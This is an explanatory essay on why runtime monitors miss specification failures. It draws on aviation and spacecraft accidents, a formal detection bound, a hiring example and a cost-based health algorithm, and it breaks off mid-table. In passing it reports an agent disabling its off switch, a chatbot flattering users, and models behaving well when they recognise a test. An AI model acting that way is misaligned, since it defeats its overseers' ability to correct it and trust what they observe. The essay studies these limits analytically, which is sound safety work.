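# Alignment failures that runtime monitoring cannot detect because the system behaves as specified

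## Intent, specification and behaviour

A specification failure occurs when a system does what its objective, training labels, grading rubric or written rules call for but misses the purpose its makers had in mind. The mistake is in the specification itself. Runtime monitoring automatically observes a system in use and raises an alarm when what it observes departs from some standard. Specification failures are hard to catch this way because, if the standard contains the same mistake, there may be no departure to detect. AI safety researchers now study the problem under several names, but engineers encountered it long before machine learning, in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, and their vocabulary is still the clearest.

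*What Went Wrong?*, a collection of case histories from the process industries, describes a site that took its firefighting water from a supply whose pressure was normally high enough. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made another supply available. Then someone shut off the main supply by mistake. The closed line trapped water under pressure, so the alarm stayed silent while the site had no water to fight a fire with. The alarm was specified only to detect low pressure, and it could do that, but its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

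A much worse case followed the same pattern on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so the designers had locked the thrust reversers until the aircraft's weight compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both gears. The pilot banked to counter a crosswind, and the right gear touched down alone, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left gear came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers deployed only then, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft had 1,275 metres of wet runway left. It ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two people died.

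*Software Engineering*, a standard textbook, says the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked as specified. But the Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes: the pilots had kept 20 knots of extra speed, accepted a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit and continued the landing when they could still have gone around. The investigators also said that the aircraft's design affected what the crew could do. A later causal analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin identified fundamental factors that the investigators had described in their report but left out of their list of causes.

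### The terms

Intent is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the written or encoded description of what the system should do. Behaviour is what the system does. A malfunction is behaviour that departs from the specification. In a specification failure, the behaviour matches the specification, but the specification does not capture the intent.

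Safety researchers at DeepMind drew the same distinction in a 2018 blog post, where they called the levels the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, in this case that the robot move the mug to a given place within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a mathematical expression that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. Alexander (2018) makes the fair point, in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the gap between the ideal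 and revealed specifications is not peculiar to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning only adds new ways of producing it.

The people whose intent a system is meant to follow may want something bad. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or does not care. This serious problem needs a different remedy, because a perfect specification would make it worse.

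Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a solution solves the problem as stated, from validation, which checks that the stated problem corresponds to the real one. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, splits each in two. To verify a system, its developers show that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification would deliver the requirements if their assumptions about the world held. To validate it, they ask whether they have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the setting. Easterbrook regards verification as objective and, given precise enough documents, open to automation in principle. He considers validation always subjective, because people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the users need. A monitor that checks a running system against its specification automates the first half of verification.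 It would probably miss whatever belongs to validation, though establishing the formal limit on monitors takes a more careful argument.

### The formula, and where a monitor can sit

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a compact way to write down how these pieces depend on each other. Zave gives a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, as the place where the framework reached its mature form. It has three parts, which Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines as follows. A requirement R is a condition on the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. A domain assumption W (Jackson writes E, for environment) is a condition that holds in the world whatever the machine does. A specification S is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the world share, which in practice means what the sensors read and what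 the actuators move. The developers have done their job when

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that R follows by deduction from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift car to stop level with the floor, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The domain assumptions, which link the sensor and motor to the car's position, are that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So a machine that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If someone fits a heavier car that coasts for 12 inches, the machine will still meet S, but passengers will trip.

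For the thrust reversers at Warsaw, a simplified version runs like this:

- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: the control system unlocks the reversers if and only if both main shock absorbers carry enough load.
- W: both main shock absorbers carry enough load if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

(Easterbrook's version of the story uses wheel rotation instead of shock absorbers. On the real aircraft, wheel speed mattered for the brakes and spoilers, but not for the reversers.) The deduction is sound and the software met S, but W was false for nine seconds. R is also less clear than it looks, because for most of that time the right gear and the nose gear were on the runway and the left gear was not, so it is unclear whether the aircraft had "landed". Jackson warns about everyday words like this, and asks, for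 example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight.

A false W is only one way the scheme can fail. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of course slides, uses the example of a traffic light. S guarantees that crossing directions never show green together, and R is that crossing traffic does not collide. R follows from S only if we also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work. According to the slides, when the deduction fails, either the system does too little, the developers have assumed too little about the world, or the requirement is wrong. The last possibility is the most serious here, because if R misstates the intent, the system can fail the people who wanted it even when W is true, the deduction is valid and the software is correct.

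The formula also shows that "monitoring the system" can mean at least three different things, depending on which letter the monitor checks.

| Monitor placed on | Firefighting water | Warsaw landing |
|---|---|---|
| S | Confirm that the alarm sounds when line pressure is low | Confirm that the reversers unlock exactly when both shock absorbers carry load |
| W | Compare line pressure with flow or valve position | Compare the shock-absorber signals with the radio altimeter |
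| R | Open a hydrant at intervals | Compare the distance needed to stop with the runway left |

A monitor on S would have raised no alarm in either case. A monitor on W would have detected a discrepancy at Warsaw: the flight recorder shows a radio altitude within two feet of zero from the moment the right gear touched, while the left shock absorber registered no contact for nine seconds. A monitor on R does not need a theory of what has gone wrong, but it may warn late. A warning is also useful only to someone who can act on it, and the Warsaw crew noticed at once that the wheel brakes were not working.

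Monitors on W and R need an independent reference, meaning a standard that was not derived from the specification under test and can therefore conflict with it. This costs money because it usually requires another sensor or data source. It also takes imagination, because somebody has to suspect an assumption before deciding to measure it. Easterbrook asks what would happen if mice stowed away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and used the wheels for exercise, and concludes that developers can never be sure they have thought of every way W could fail.

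The same structure appears in recent proposals for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification (a statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The world model corresponds to W. The safety specification, despite its name, is closer to R than to S, because it concerns effects in the world and not signals at the machine's edge. This improves on checking outputs alone, but any guarantee from the verifier still depends on the world model and the safety specification. Whether the model matches reality and the specification matches intent is a question of validation.

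### Failures that are easy to confuse with it

The simplest alternative is an ordinary bug, as in Jackson's example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose accidents he traces to fairly straightforward programming errors. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), defines a bug as behaviour "inconsistent with the specification, i.e. the intended functionality, of a system". This definition equates specification with intent. That is harmless when looking for malfunctions, but it means the definition cannot describe the Warsaw case.

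A system can also fail because it meets inputs unlike those it was trained on. DeepMind (2017) reported experiments in which a simulated agent learned to avoid lava but ran straight into the lava when the researchers moved it. The objective was not at fault, because it still counted lava as a loss, and a monitor that checked for contact with lava would have caught the failure on the first run. In another test environment, an agent learned to press a button that disabled its off switch, and its reward for reaching the goal included no penalty for doing so. The agent did well by its reward, and the researchers could call the result a failure only because they had a separate idea of what they wanted.

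Training can also produce a goal that differs from the reward, though this case is more speculative, at least for the most capable systems. Suppose a developer rewards a delivery robot for reaching the depot, and during training the depot is always the green building. The robot may learn to head for green buildings instead. It would still earn full reward until someone repainted the depot, and checking the reward function would reveal no error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists specification errors, changed conditions and learned objectives that diverge from the intended ones as distinct mechanisms. An earlier and much-cited taxonomy, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), similarly sorts its research problems partly by whether the trouble comes from "having the wrong objective function".

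Specification gaming, by contrast, falls into this category. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they compare it to a student copying homework to get the right answers. Learning systems do search, but a specification can fail without the search for loopholes that the word "gaming" suggests, as it did with the fire-water alarm, which was a pressure switch.

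These boundaries are less firm than they sound. If the training data count as part of the specification, the lava agent arguably behaved as specified, because the data included no examples of moved lava. Whether a system behaved "as specified" depends on which specification one means, and an AI system usually has several. A language model has a training reward, written rules for its conduct, and a pre-release test suite, and these can conflict. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, for instance, did well on users' approval but flattered them in ways that OpenAI's written guidance discouraged.

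Kohli and colleagues show an image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. If each pixel changes by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture a race car with the same confidence. Such a classifier can have excellent accuracy on an ordinary test set and still have a bug under a specification that invisible changes must not alter the answer. Anyone who says a system behaves "as specified" therefore always needs to say which specification they mean. A disagreement between two specifications is useful evidence because it shows that at least one of them differs from the intent.

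### How often the specification was at fault

The best-known count of the causes of industrial control system failures comes from a guide by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

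The 44% figure is 15 out of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had drawn its cases at random, a sample that small would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The cases were probably not chosen at random. According to its web page, HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is meant to raise awareness through case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented, and a regulator choosing instructive cases may well end up with a lot of bad specifications. The analysis also dates from the first edition, in 1995. HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite advances in technology, which is plausible for the lessons but harder to defend for the percentages. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a count of incidents leaves out specification failures that never produce a visible one.

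The evidence for spacecraft is more strongly worded but has less numerical support. Leveson writes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements. The software did what its designers intended, but the designed behaviour was unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander is the clearest example, although nobody knows for certain how it was lost. The touchdown sensors on its landing legs were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. Most likely, the software mistook the false signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

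Leveson's "almost all" is an expert's judgment, and not all five accidents in the paper clearly fit it. In the 1999 Titan/Centaur launch, an engineer entered a wrong constant, which looks more like a malfunction. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after a mix-up of metric and English units, and accounts differ on whether the specification had fixed the units. Leveson also cites harder data from Robyn Lutz, covering 387 software errors found while engineers were testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system really needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

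The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, also bears directly on monitoring, because the rocket's backup guidance computer could not protect against an error in the specification. The main computer and the backup received the same unexpected value, and both shut down as designed. The backup followed the same specification as the main computer and was meant to cover only random hardware faults.

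None of these percentages should be applied to AI systems.

Engineers wrote the rules for those older systems by hand, whereas developers of learned systems mostly specify behaviour indirectly, through a reward or a set of labels, which if anything leaves more room for error. The older cases are still relevant because the problem arose in systems far simpler than a language model, even though careful people had built and tested them.

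### Three methods and their references

Drift monitoring tests whether a system's inputs, outputs or measured performance have changed since a baseline period. Its reference is the system's own past.

Anomaly detection flags individual cases, or whole patterns of behaviour, that differ from what someone has taken as normal, a judgement usually based on earlier data.

Behavioural evaluation means giving a system chosen tasks and scoring what it does, either before release or on samples from real use. The scoring relies on an answer key, a rubric or a judge.

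In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of this field. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and they use "monitoring" broadly, for any type of measurement after deployment. They sort it into six categories, each with a guiding question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
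- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to humans and of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The word "continue" in the functionality question implies that the system once worked as intended. A drift monitor is a sensible tool for detecting when such a system stops doing so. The question fits less well where the system never worked as intended, because the baseline then contains the fault. The questions about human factors and large-scale impacts are closer to intent but much harder to turn into a measurement. Rao and colleagues found that, on functionality, practitioners were less worried about what to monitor than about how to do it. Across monitoring as a whole,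 it was less clear what to monitor, and one workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

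## Why a monitor cannot find a fault in the standard it applies

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies how to check programs while they run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A trace is a record of what the system did. In the simplest case, the monitor checks whether the current trace belongs to a set of acceptable traces. Engineers rarely write out that set themselves, and typically use software to generate the monitor from a high-level specification.

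An argument follows almost at once:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on its observations and its reference, and it raises an alarm when the observations depart from the reference.
2. The reference comes from the specification.
3. The system's behaviour meets the specification.
4. So the monitor raises no alarm, whatever the intent was.

The premises do not mention the intent, so the conclusion holds however badly the specification misses it.

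*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports an example of this from a pedestrian detector for a simulated car. For any object the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, the monitor required the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to flag. Yang and Wang call this "a specification gap, not a monitor failure", and they propose a further rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian a statue. Checking that rule requires knowing what the object really is. A simulator records this information,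 but a car on the road does not have it, so the monitor would need a new observation as well as a new rule.

The conclusion that the monitor raises no alarm is too strong, because real monitors sometimes raise false alarms. This leaves open the possibility that a noisy monitor would raise alarms more often when the specification is wrong. A version of the argument with two possible worlds rules that out.

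### Two worlds with the same observations

Suppose the specification captures the intent in one world and misses it in another. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the monitor receives, including the reference, in the first world, and let Q be the distribution in the second. If the reference comes from the specification, and the specification is the same in both worlds, then the reference does not help the monitor tell the worlds apart.

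The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under P, and the detection rate is the probability of an alarm under Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of observations:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all sets A, of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The claim is that, for every monitor,

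detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

To prove the bound, let A be the set of observations on which the monitor raises an alarm. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false-alarm rate is P(A), so the difference Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the maximum of that difference over all sets. If the monitor also uses chance, we can treat it as drawing its random number first. Each possible number gives an ordinary monitor with its own alarm set, and the bound holds for every one of them, so it holds for their average. When P and Q are identical, Q(A) equals P(A) for every A, so every monitor has the same alarm rate in both worlds.

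Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the same bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound cases that the monitor does not flag. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance. Xu calls the inequality classical, and Scarlett notes in the course slides *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* that it holds "essentially by definition". The slides also include the data processing inequality, which implies that no processing of the observations can increase TV. A better statistic, or a larger model to read the logs, therefore cannot raise this bound.

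Xu tested the bound on a privacy problem by asking language models to judge whether an assistant had given a customer the customer's own data or someone else's. When Xu drew the values so that both cases had the same distribution, nine models averaged within a point of 50%, which is the best any monitor could do. When the leak was so blatant that the total variation distance was 1 and a 20-line program caught every case, the same models averaged only 60.9%, far below the maximum the bound allows.

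### A hiring screener

In an invented example, a company wants to hire people who do the job well. It keeps no record of job quality, but its payroll shows who stays, so it trains a screening model to predict whether an applicant would stay for a year. The model recommends 400 of 1,000 applicants and predicts that they have an average 80% chance of staying. The company hires them all, and a year later 320 are still there, as the model predicted. Of the 600 applicants the company rejected, 180 would have stayed.

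In one world, good workers are more likely to stay, and 90% of the people who stay do the job well, compared with 20% of those who leave. In the other, good workers get better offers and leave, so only 40% of the people who stay do the job well, compared with 90% of those who leave. Suppose the same rates hold among the applicants the company rejected.

| | Staying goes with good work | Good workers leave |
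|---|---|---|
| People hired | 400 | 400 |
| Stayed a year | 320 | 320 |
| Stayed and did the job well | 288 | 128 |
| Left and did the job well | 16 | 72 |
| Good workers among the hires | 76% | 50% |
| Good workers among all applicants | 55% | 65% |

In the world where good workers leave, the company would do better to pick applicants at random, but the model meets its specification equally well in both worlds.

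The logs contain each applicant's details, the model's score, the hiring decision and any leaving date. By construction, these records have the same distribution in both worlds, and only the quality of people's work, which nobody records, differs. A drift monitor on the scores is equally likely to report a change in either world. A check of predicted against actual retention finds that both are 80% in each world. If some other monitor gives a false alarm in 2% of months in the world where good workers stay, it will also go off in 2% of months in the world where they leave.

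A language model reading the logs might well warn, as anyone who knows about hiring could, that a year's stay is an obviously poor stand-in for good work. But it would give this warning equally often in both worlds, because the warning comes from general knowledge about jobs and not from anything in these logs. The company therefore can't use the warning to determine which world it is in, though the warning could still be valuable as a reason to investigate.

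### Widening the observations

The easiest fix is to record more data. Suppose supervisors accurately rate the work of a random sample of hires, including people who later leave. A hire is a mismatch if they stay but work badly, or leave but work well. Mismatches make up 12% of hires in the world where staying goes with good work and 66% in the other, so the total variation distance between the two worlds for a single rated hire rises from 0 to 0.54. If the company rates twenty hires and raises an alarm when at least eight are mismatches, it will detect the bad specification 99.5% of the time and raise a false alarm about once in 700 tries.

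But the ratings must add information beyond the leaving date. If supervisors give good marks to everyone who stays, the leaving date determines the rating, and the distance falls back to 0. If they judge honestly but are right only seven times in ten, the distance per hire is 0.22, and the company needs about 160 ratings for roughly the same reliability. Measuring outcomes has other practical problems, such as delay, but the two-world argument does not rule it out.

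Even a broad monitoring programme can omit the one measurement that would matter. Rao and colleagues use a broad definition but restrict their survey to the AI system and the components it interacts with directly, leaving out societal indicators and wider economic trends. They also list defining metrics for benefits to people among the field's open challenges.

Sometimes a failure shows up later in something the company already records. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which a system emits the same visible signal at every step and an invisible error may occur at some point. An observer can infer the error if the signal changes afterwards, but not if it stays the same. In one variant, there is no limit on how long the observer may have to wait for the change. Bad hiring might work like that variant, with customers eventually leaving and the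 loss appearing in the sales figures, perhaps years after the company adopted the screener.

Bollig's observer can be certain that an error has occurred only if every run that fits the observations contains one, whereas the total variation bound concerns probability. Xu warns against confusing certainty with probability. With the twenty ratings, for example, any pattern could occur in either world, so the company can never be certain which world it is in, but it can identify the right one more than 99% of the time.

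A monitor's observations can also be too coarse to reveal a fault. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) studies software agents that act on someone's behalf, behind a gate that permits or blocks each action. It proves that the gate's decisions alone cannot identify the set of behaviours that the agent's owners originally approved. The proof takes two runs that the gate permits, only one of which belongs to the approved set. Both produce the same "permit", so any rule that uses only the gate's output must classify them alike. This limit does not apply if the gate itself compares behaviour with a record of what the owners approved.

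A monitor could also look inside the system. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave badly only in contexts that testers rarely sample. It derives a minimum error for any test that uses only inputs and outputs, and shows that probes of the model's internals can avoid it. Probes would not help the hiring company, because the screener never received any data on job quality and so its internals would also be the same in both worlds.

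### Taking the reference from somewhere else

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers on this type of aircraft control the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one sends the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the one ranked healthier could no longer send anything. It computed the right commands, but the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

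Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, points out that a monitor checking the computers' low-level requirements would have missed this, because those requirements caused the problem. Rushby suggests taking the monitored properties from an assurance case, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is safe. A monitor might then check that the pumps run at least once an hour, or that the tanks feeding the engines stay above a minimum level. Such rules are based on what keeps an aircraft flying, and they can conflict with the software's requirements.

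The same proposal covers domain assumptions. Rushby writes an assurance case as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This is Jackson and Zave's formula with the domain assumption W broken into a list. Once engineers have written an assumption down, they can ask whether a monitor could check it. Leucker and Schallhart likewise recommend checking assumptions about the environment at runtime. A violated assumption may not matter in the current situation, so logging the violation may be enough.

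Some assumptions cannot be checked at all. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after the unit that supplied its air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby considers it infeasible to monitor that assumption directly, because this would require a reliable way to tell when a component is faulty, and fault tolerance would be easy if engineers had one.

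The hiring company assumes that people who stay do the job well. Checking this would require the same job ratings as before. Monitoring an assumption therefore mostly helps decide which observation to add. It cannot help if "does the job well" is itself the wrong goal, perhaps because the company needs people who get on with its customers.

A monitor's reference can also inherit the fault without anyone deliberately copying it from the specification. One kind of anomaly detector learns what is normal by analysing the program's code. Rushby notes that if the code contains a bug or a false assumption, so does the model of normal behaviour, and the monitor is useless against it. He prefers models built from the program's behaviour during thorough tests, because engineers would have found and fixed any faulty behaviour there. That works for malfunctions, but it does little for a specification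 failure when the tests come from the same specification, because the faulty behaviour passes them.

An independent reference may itself be wrong. In May 1997 the display system of an American Airlines A300 registered a real roll rate above 40 degrees a second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. The pilots lost all their instruments while trying to recover from a violent upset. When a monitor and a system disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong, and in flight there may not be time to do so.

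Alarms reveal some faulty specifications, but mainly those that are too strict. Yang and Wang note that a pattern of violations may indicate an overly stringent rule. When people review the flagged cases and decide that the behaviour was fine, they relax the rule. A rule that is too loose, like the one that ignored the statues, produces no flagged cases to review. Ordinary operation therefore tends to correct only the overly strict specifications, unless somebody also reviews cases that raised no alarm.

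### When the system has its own picture of the intent

In a specification failure, the system's behaviour meets the specification by definition, but the system can still produce other evidence that something is wrong. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what employers want, and some models reason explicitly about whether an instruction serves its purpose. If a model had access to relevant information, such as a manager's email complaining about recent hires, its reasoning might differ between the two worlds even though its final scores did not. A monitor that reads the reasoning could use that difference.

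A model that recognises it is being tested may behave exactly as a sound system would. Observations from the test would then look the same for both, even if the two would behave differently in real use.

### What "never" can mean

A monitor cannot detect a specification failure from a given set of observations and a given reference if both have the same distribution whether or not the specification is right. This does not mean that a monitor can never detect a specification failure. The twenty job ratings are a counterexample, and a monitor on the A340's fuel tanks would be another. If the distributions differ slightly between those two cases, more data can make up for the small difference, but no amount of data helps if they are identical.

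Anyone who claims that a failure is undetectable should be able to describe two worlds, one where the specification is right and one where it is wrong, that would produce the same records. Anyone who disagrees should be able to name something the monitor receives that would differ between the two worlds.

In practice the limit is stricter than this wording suggests, because the same people often choose both the specification and what gets logged. If a company had thought job quality important enough to record, it would probably have trained the screener on it.

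### Properties that no finite run can settle

Runtime verification also has a well-known limit that is easy to mistake for this one. It affects rules such as "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement". A finite record cannot prove that this rule has been violated, because a missing acknowledgement might still arrive. It also cannot prove that the rule holds, because a later request might never be acknowledged. Leucker and Schallhart give this as an example of a property that is not monitorable. A property is usually defined as monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation would allow a final verdict.

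Safety properties, which forbid something bad, are monitorable because any violation shows up within a finite run. Rushby holds that monitoring can ensure only safety properties, while Leucker and Schallhart call the belief that monitoring suits only safety properties misleading. They disagree less than it seems. One of Bollig's examples has the form "either p happens eventually, or r holds for ever". If p is "someone signs the form" and r is "the door is locked", the rule is monitorable because a signature at any time would satisfy it. But the monitor can never establish a violation, because even after the door opens, someone might still sign. A monitor can therefore catch every violation only if the property is a safety property, as Rushby maintains.

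Engineers have ways around the limit. Rushby's hourly check on the fuel pumps adds a deadline, which turns "the pumps eventually run" into a safety property. Leucker and Schallhart describe a scheme that gives provisional verdicts, so the acknowledgement rule counts as presumably false while a request is waiting and presumably true otherwise. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, favour a definition based on whether a run would be acceptable if it stopped now. Under that definition, any specification is monitorable if a program can decide this. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that some properties are useful to monitor even though they do not meet the standard definitions of monitorability.

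None of these devices would help the hiring company. The classical theory assumes that the monitor observes everything that has happened so far, and the difficulty is that it cannot observe the future. The company could keep its logs indefinitely and still not know which world it was in. Conversely, a rule such as "score every application within a day" is monitorable, and a monitor could enforce it without fail while the screener kept choosing the wrong people.

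### Inferring the intent from what people do

If the specification cannot be trusted, a monitor cannot determine the intent behind it from people's behaviour alone. The hiring company could record which employees its managers promote, but those records would not establish what the managers value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this limit applies even to an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

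They split a person into a reward function R, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting policy π, the full pattern of behaviour, and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them. The proof is trivial: take a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. A less trivial case reverses everything. Define the planner −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

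(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so a person who wants R and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

Suppose managers promote the people who have stayed longest. They may value loyalty and be good at rewarding it, value good work but be bad at recognising it, or dislike loyalty and keep rewarding it by mistake. All three explanations fit the same promotions, and more promotions of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

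Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference fails here. The reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs, and some absurd accounts are simpler still. In one of them, the person wants nothing and just does what they do, so the account takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. This part of the paper is less than a full proof, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and the results assume a "reasonable" one.

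The mistake can lead to a bad decision. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that draws on the paper, notes that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever favour one over the other, and that this is harmless for anyone who only wants predictions. But the hiring company wants to act on what it infers. It should keep the screener if its managers value loyalty, and probably replace it if they value good work.

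People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about someone's goals or rationality, which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this with Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Under the theorem, the company can still learn its managers' intent, but it has to bring an assumption of its own. Even asking the managers directly assumes that they mostly know what they want and say so.

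## Wrong prediction targets and wrong labels

The hiring company wanted people who do the job well, but it trained its screener to predict who would stay for a year. Most predictive models involve a similar substitution. The target is the quantity somebody cares about, and the label is the recorded value the model learns to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into two steps. Developers first decide how the label will stand for the target, often without noticing that they have made a decision, and then train a model to predict the label. Testing the model on records held out from training only checks how well it predicts the label. Checking how well the label represents the target would require records of the target.

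The company has the wrong target if it looks for good work when it needs people who get on with customers. It has a poor label if good work is the right target but staying for a year is a bad measure of it. It has a recording error if staying for a year is a good label but payroll enters some of the leaving dates wrongly.

A model trained on a wrong target or a poor label still scores as accurate, because accuracy is measured by agreement with the label. Random recording errors, by contrast, lower measured accuracy. If payroll gets one record in ten wrong, even perfect predictions will match only 90% of the records, and nobody could tell from that figure whether the records were bad or the applicants were hard to predict. Systematic recording errors behave more like a poor label. If one branch never records which employees leave, the model can learn that people at that branch stay, and its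 measured accuracy will be high.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which we imagine a model that predicts its label perfectly and ask what would still worry us about it. The hiring company would worry that good workers leave.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, as well as the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and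 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a score for health needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

As a prediction of cost, the score worked about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings agreed: at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. If R is the score, C is the next year's cost and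 H is illness, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both can be true because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They call the resulting error "label choice bias".

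To estimate how much this mattered, they simulated an algorithm without the gap in illness. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the marginal patients in the two groups were equally ill. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would probably not raise it this much, because the simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance.

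A more realistic test was to train new models on the hospital's data and change only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
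| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

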